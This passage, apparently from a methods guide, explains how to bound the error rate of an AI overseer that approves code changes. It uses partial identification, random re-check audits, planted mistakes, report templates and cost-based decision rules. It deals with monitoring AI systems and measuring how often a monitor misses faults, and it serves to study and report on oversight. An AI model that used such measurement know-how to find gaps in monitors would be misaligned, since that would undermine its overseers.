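Even if all five estimates had come out near 1%, they could all have been wrong in the same direction. Comparing estimates can reveal differences in their biases, but not a bias they all share. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, therefore advise researchers to compare methods whose main biases are unrelated and, ideally, run in opposite directions, and to state the expected direction of each bias. If one estimate errs low and another errs high, the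 true error rate lies between them.

Most of the operator's methods tend to underestimate the error rate, but the audit can provide a high estimate. The auditors found 32 mistakes among 400 suspicious approvals, or 8%. If suspicious approvals are wrong at least as often as the others, at most 8% of all 10,000 approvals are wrong.

### Narrowing the range one assumption at a time

Economists call this kind of reasoning partial identification, in which the data and some believable assumptions confine a quantity to a range rather than a single value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, recommends starting with no assumptions about the missing data. Each unchecked case could then be right or wrong, so the range is as wide as the share of cases nobody has checked.

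Before the re-check, the operator knows of 60 wrong approvals and 368 that auditors found sound. The other 9,572 could all be sound or all be wrong, so the error share is between 0.6% and 96%. Each further assumption narrows the range:

| Assumption added | Error share |
|---|---|
| None, except that the confirmed findings are correct | 0.6% to 96% |
| Suspicious approvals are wrong at least as often as the rest | 0.6% to 8% |
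| The 600 are a random sample, and reviewers recognise at least 70% of wrong approvals and object to at most 1% of sound ones | 0.6% to 5.0% |
| Reviewers never object to a sound approval | 1.0% to 5.0% |
| Reviewers recognise every wrong approval | 1.0% to 3.5% |
| Planted mistakes are exactly as hard to catch as genuine ones | 1.0% to 2.0% |

The second row follows Manski and Molinari's *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020). By 6 April 2020, Italy had tested only about 1.2% of its population, so test results alone provided almost no information about the rest. But people generally needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test. Manski and Molinari therefore assumed that infection was at least as common among the tested as among the untested, and concluded that between 0.3% and 51% of Italians had been infected.

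The upper limit was so high mainly because they allowed for up to 40% of negative results being wrong. If every negative had been right, the limit would have been about 18%. The operator's 8% limit is also sensitive to missed errors. If just 5% of the 368 approvals that the auditors judged sound were actually wrong, it would rise to nearly 13%.

Even a wide range can rule out some values. In Italy, 12.5% of confirmed cases had died, but the range implied that at most 8.6% of all infected people had. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) got considerably tighter bounds from assumptions about the direction of selection by limiting the test's sensitivity instead of the share of negative results that were wrong. That share depends on how common infection is, so limiting it partly assumes the quantity being estimated.

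The third row uses the re-check, and random selection does most of the work. If the 600 were just 600 more checked approvals, chosen in some unknown way, the upper limit with no other assumption would still be about 91%. For fallible reviewers, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, give a simple formula. If reviewers recognise at least a share a of wrong approvals and correctly pass at least a share b of sound ones, then

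(observed share + b − 1) / b ≤ error share ≤ observed share / a

If the re-check catches 70% of the overseer's mistakes (a = 70%), its upper limit rises from 3.5% to 5.0%. If it accepts 99% of the overseer's correct decisions (b = 99%), its lower limit falls from 1.0% to almost zero, so the 60 known mistakes set the lower limit instead. Confirming every objection the re-check raises brings its lower limit back to 1.0%.

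Asking more AI models to judge the approvals would not add a row to the table. The same paper proves that if the models' errors can depend on one another in any way, their verdicts alone leave the range at 0% to 100%. The range stays that wide even if wrong approvals are assumed to draw at least as many objections as sound ones, because the verdicts could still be unrelated to the truth. The verdicts become useful once someone has measured limits on the models' error rates. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) therefore recommends a random human audit as the main method, and a panel of AI judges to check how much the answer depends on assumptions.

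The last row combines two intervals. If planted mistakes are as hard to catch as genuine ones, 70 catches out of 100 imply an error share between 0.8% and 2.0%. The re-check implies 1.0% to 3.5%, so the two intervals overlap from 1.0% to 2.0%. Each interval has a 95% chance of being right, so the chance that both are is at least 90%. If they had not overlapped, at least one assumption would have been in doubt. An operator who is confident only that one of the two is right, without knowing which, has to report the full range they cover, 0.8% to 3.5%.

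Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions but make them less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The true error share of 2.0% is well inside every range except the last, where it is at the edge. If the planted mistakes had been slightly easier to catch, the last range would have excluded it. An operator who doubts that the planted mistakes are realistic should report 1.0% to 3.5%, or 1.0% to 5.0% if nobody has tested the reviewers.

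### What a usable report contains

Suppose one version of the overseer gave all 10,000 approvals between January and June, and the operator stopped collecting discoveries at the end of September. A short report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rate | Error share of approvals: wrong approvals ÷ all approvals |
| Cohort | All 10,000 approvals of code changes, January to June |
| Overseer | Model version, instructions, flagging threshold, and any filter before human review |
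| Follow-up | 3 to 9 months after approval |
| Re-check | 600 approvals (6%), drawn at random; 12 wrong, 588 sound, none undecided |
| Main result | 2.0%, 95% interval 1.0% to 3.5%, if reviewers judge every case correctly |
| Allowing for missed faults | 1.0% to 5.0%, if reviewers recognise at least 70% of wrong approvals |
| Other estimates | 0.6%, 0.9%, 1.1% and 1.3%, each with its assumption and probable bias |
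| Miss rate | 40%, interval 25% to 54%, from the same re-check and 300 confirmed catches |
| What would change the conclusion that the error share is below 5% | 20 or more faults in the re-check, or evidence that reviewers recognise fewer than 70% of wrong approvals |

A sceptical reader can use the last entry to decide what to test. For example, someone could give the reviewers known mistakes that the overseer missed and check whether the reviewers recognise at least 70% of them.

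The entry for the overseer has to include its configuration and any filtering as well as the model's name. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which compares experiments on AI classification with UK guidance and the EU's AI Act, found that configuration and filtering changed both the reported accuracy and the share of cases that would reach human reviewers. The guidance and the Act do not consistently require organisations to report those effects.

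The report should give counts as well as percentages, so that readers can calculate the interval themselves. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined nine public documents on frontier AI models and found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. Its reporting template includes an exact upper confidence limit and, where cases are related, a separate interval that allows for clustering.

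An error rate means little without the share of cases that received a verdict, a principle Kwon traces to work by Chow in 1970. If reviewers had found 12 faults but couldn't decide on another 60 approvals, the share of wrong approvals in the sample could be anything from 2% to 12%. Even for decided cases, a comparison with fallible human labels measures agreement with the labelers, not correctness, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

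The operator should also say whether they fixed the number of re-checks in advance. Someone who recalculates the interval after every check and stops when it looks good will report a misleading one. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, each with up to 3,000 cases, and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each case. The interval contained the true value every time in only 53.5% of the audits. A wider kind of interval, designed for repeated recalculation, did so in 99.5%.

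Readers will want to compare overseers, but the midpoints of their ranges are a poor basis for comparison. When the same researchers simulated ranges whose centres were slightly off, ranking by midpoint almost never put every system in its correct place. It is safer to call one overseer better only if its whole range lies below the other's.

### Choosing between the central value and the upper limit

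The right figure for a decision depends on what a wrong approval costs. Suppose an operator can have a person check each approval before it takes effect, which costs $3 and catches every fault, and that a wrong approval costs $100. The cost per approval is then:

| | Error share 1.0% | Error share 2.0% | Error share 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the overseer | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.50 |
| Check every approval | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |

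Checking saves money if the error share is above 3%. Relying on the overseer is therefore cheaper at the central value of 2.0%, but checking is cheaper at the upper limit of 3.5%. If a wrong approval cost $200, checking would save money above 1.5%, which includes both values.

Manski describes two rules for choosing when nobody can credibly say how likely each value in the range is. Under the maximin rule, the operator picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Relying on the overseer could cost $3.50, more than checking everything would, so the operator should check everything. Under the minimax-regret rule, the operator works out the most that each option could waste compared with the better choice, then picks the option with the smaller figure. Relying on the overseer could waste up to $0.50 (if the error share is 3.5%), and checking could waste up to $2.00 (if it is 1.0%), so the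 operator should rely on the overseer. With costs like these, minimising regret leads to the same choice as using the midpoint of the range, 2.25%, which is close to the central value.

The central value is suitable when wrong approvals are frequent and reversible and each does little damage. A company that makes thousands of small payments will bear roughly the average loss, so a budget based on the upper limit would usually be too large. The upper limit is better when a single wrong approval could destroy something irreplaceable. The operator should then also take that limit from a row with weaker assumptions, such as the one with an upper limit of 5.0%.

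Sometimes the lower limit is the cautious one. Iowa Medicaid's *Extrapolating Error Rate from Statistical Sampling to Larger Populations* (2023) describes how the state's health programme estimates overpayments from a sample. Staff subtract about 4.18 percentage points from the error rate they find before applying it to all payments, which makes them less likely to overestimate the total. An operator claiming a refund from the overseer's supplier might use the lower limit for the same reason.

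An operator need not treat every approval alike. If it is possible to check only some of them, minimax regret calls for checking a share of

0.50 / (0.50 + 2.00) = 20%

The operator can then waste at most $0.40 per approval, whether the error share turns out to be 1.0% or 3.5%. If a computer randomly picks which fifth of the approvals to check, the checks will also narrow the range for the next decision.
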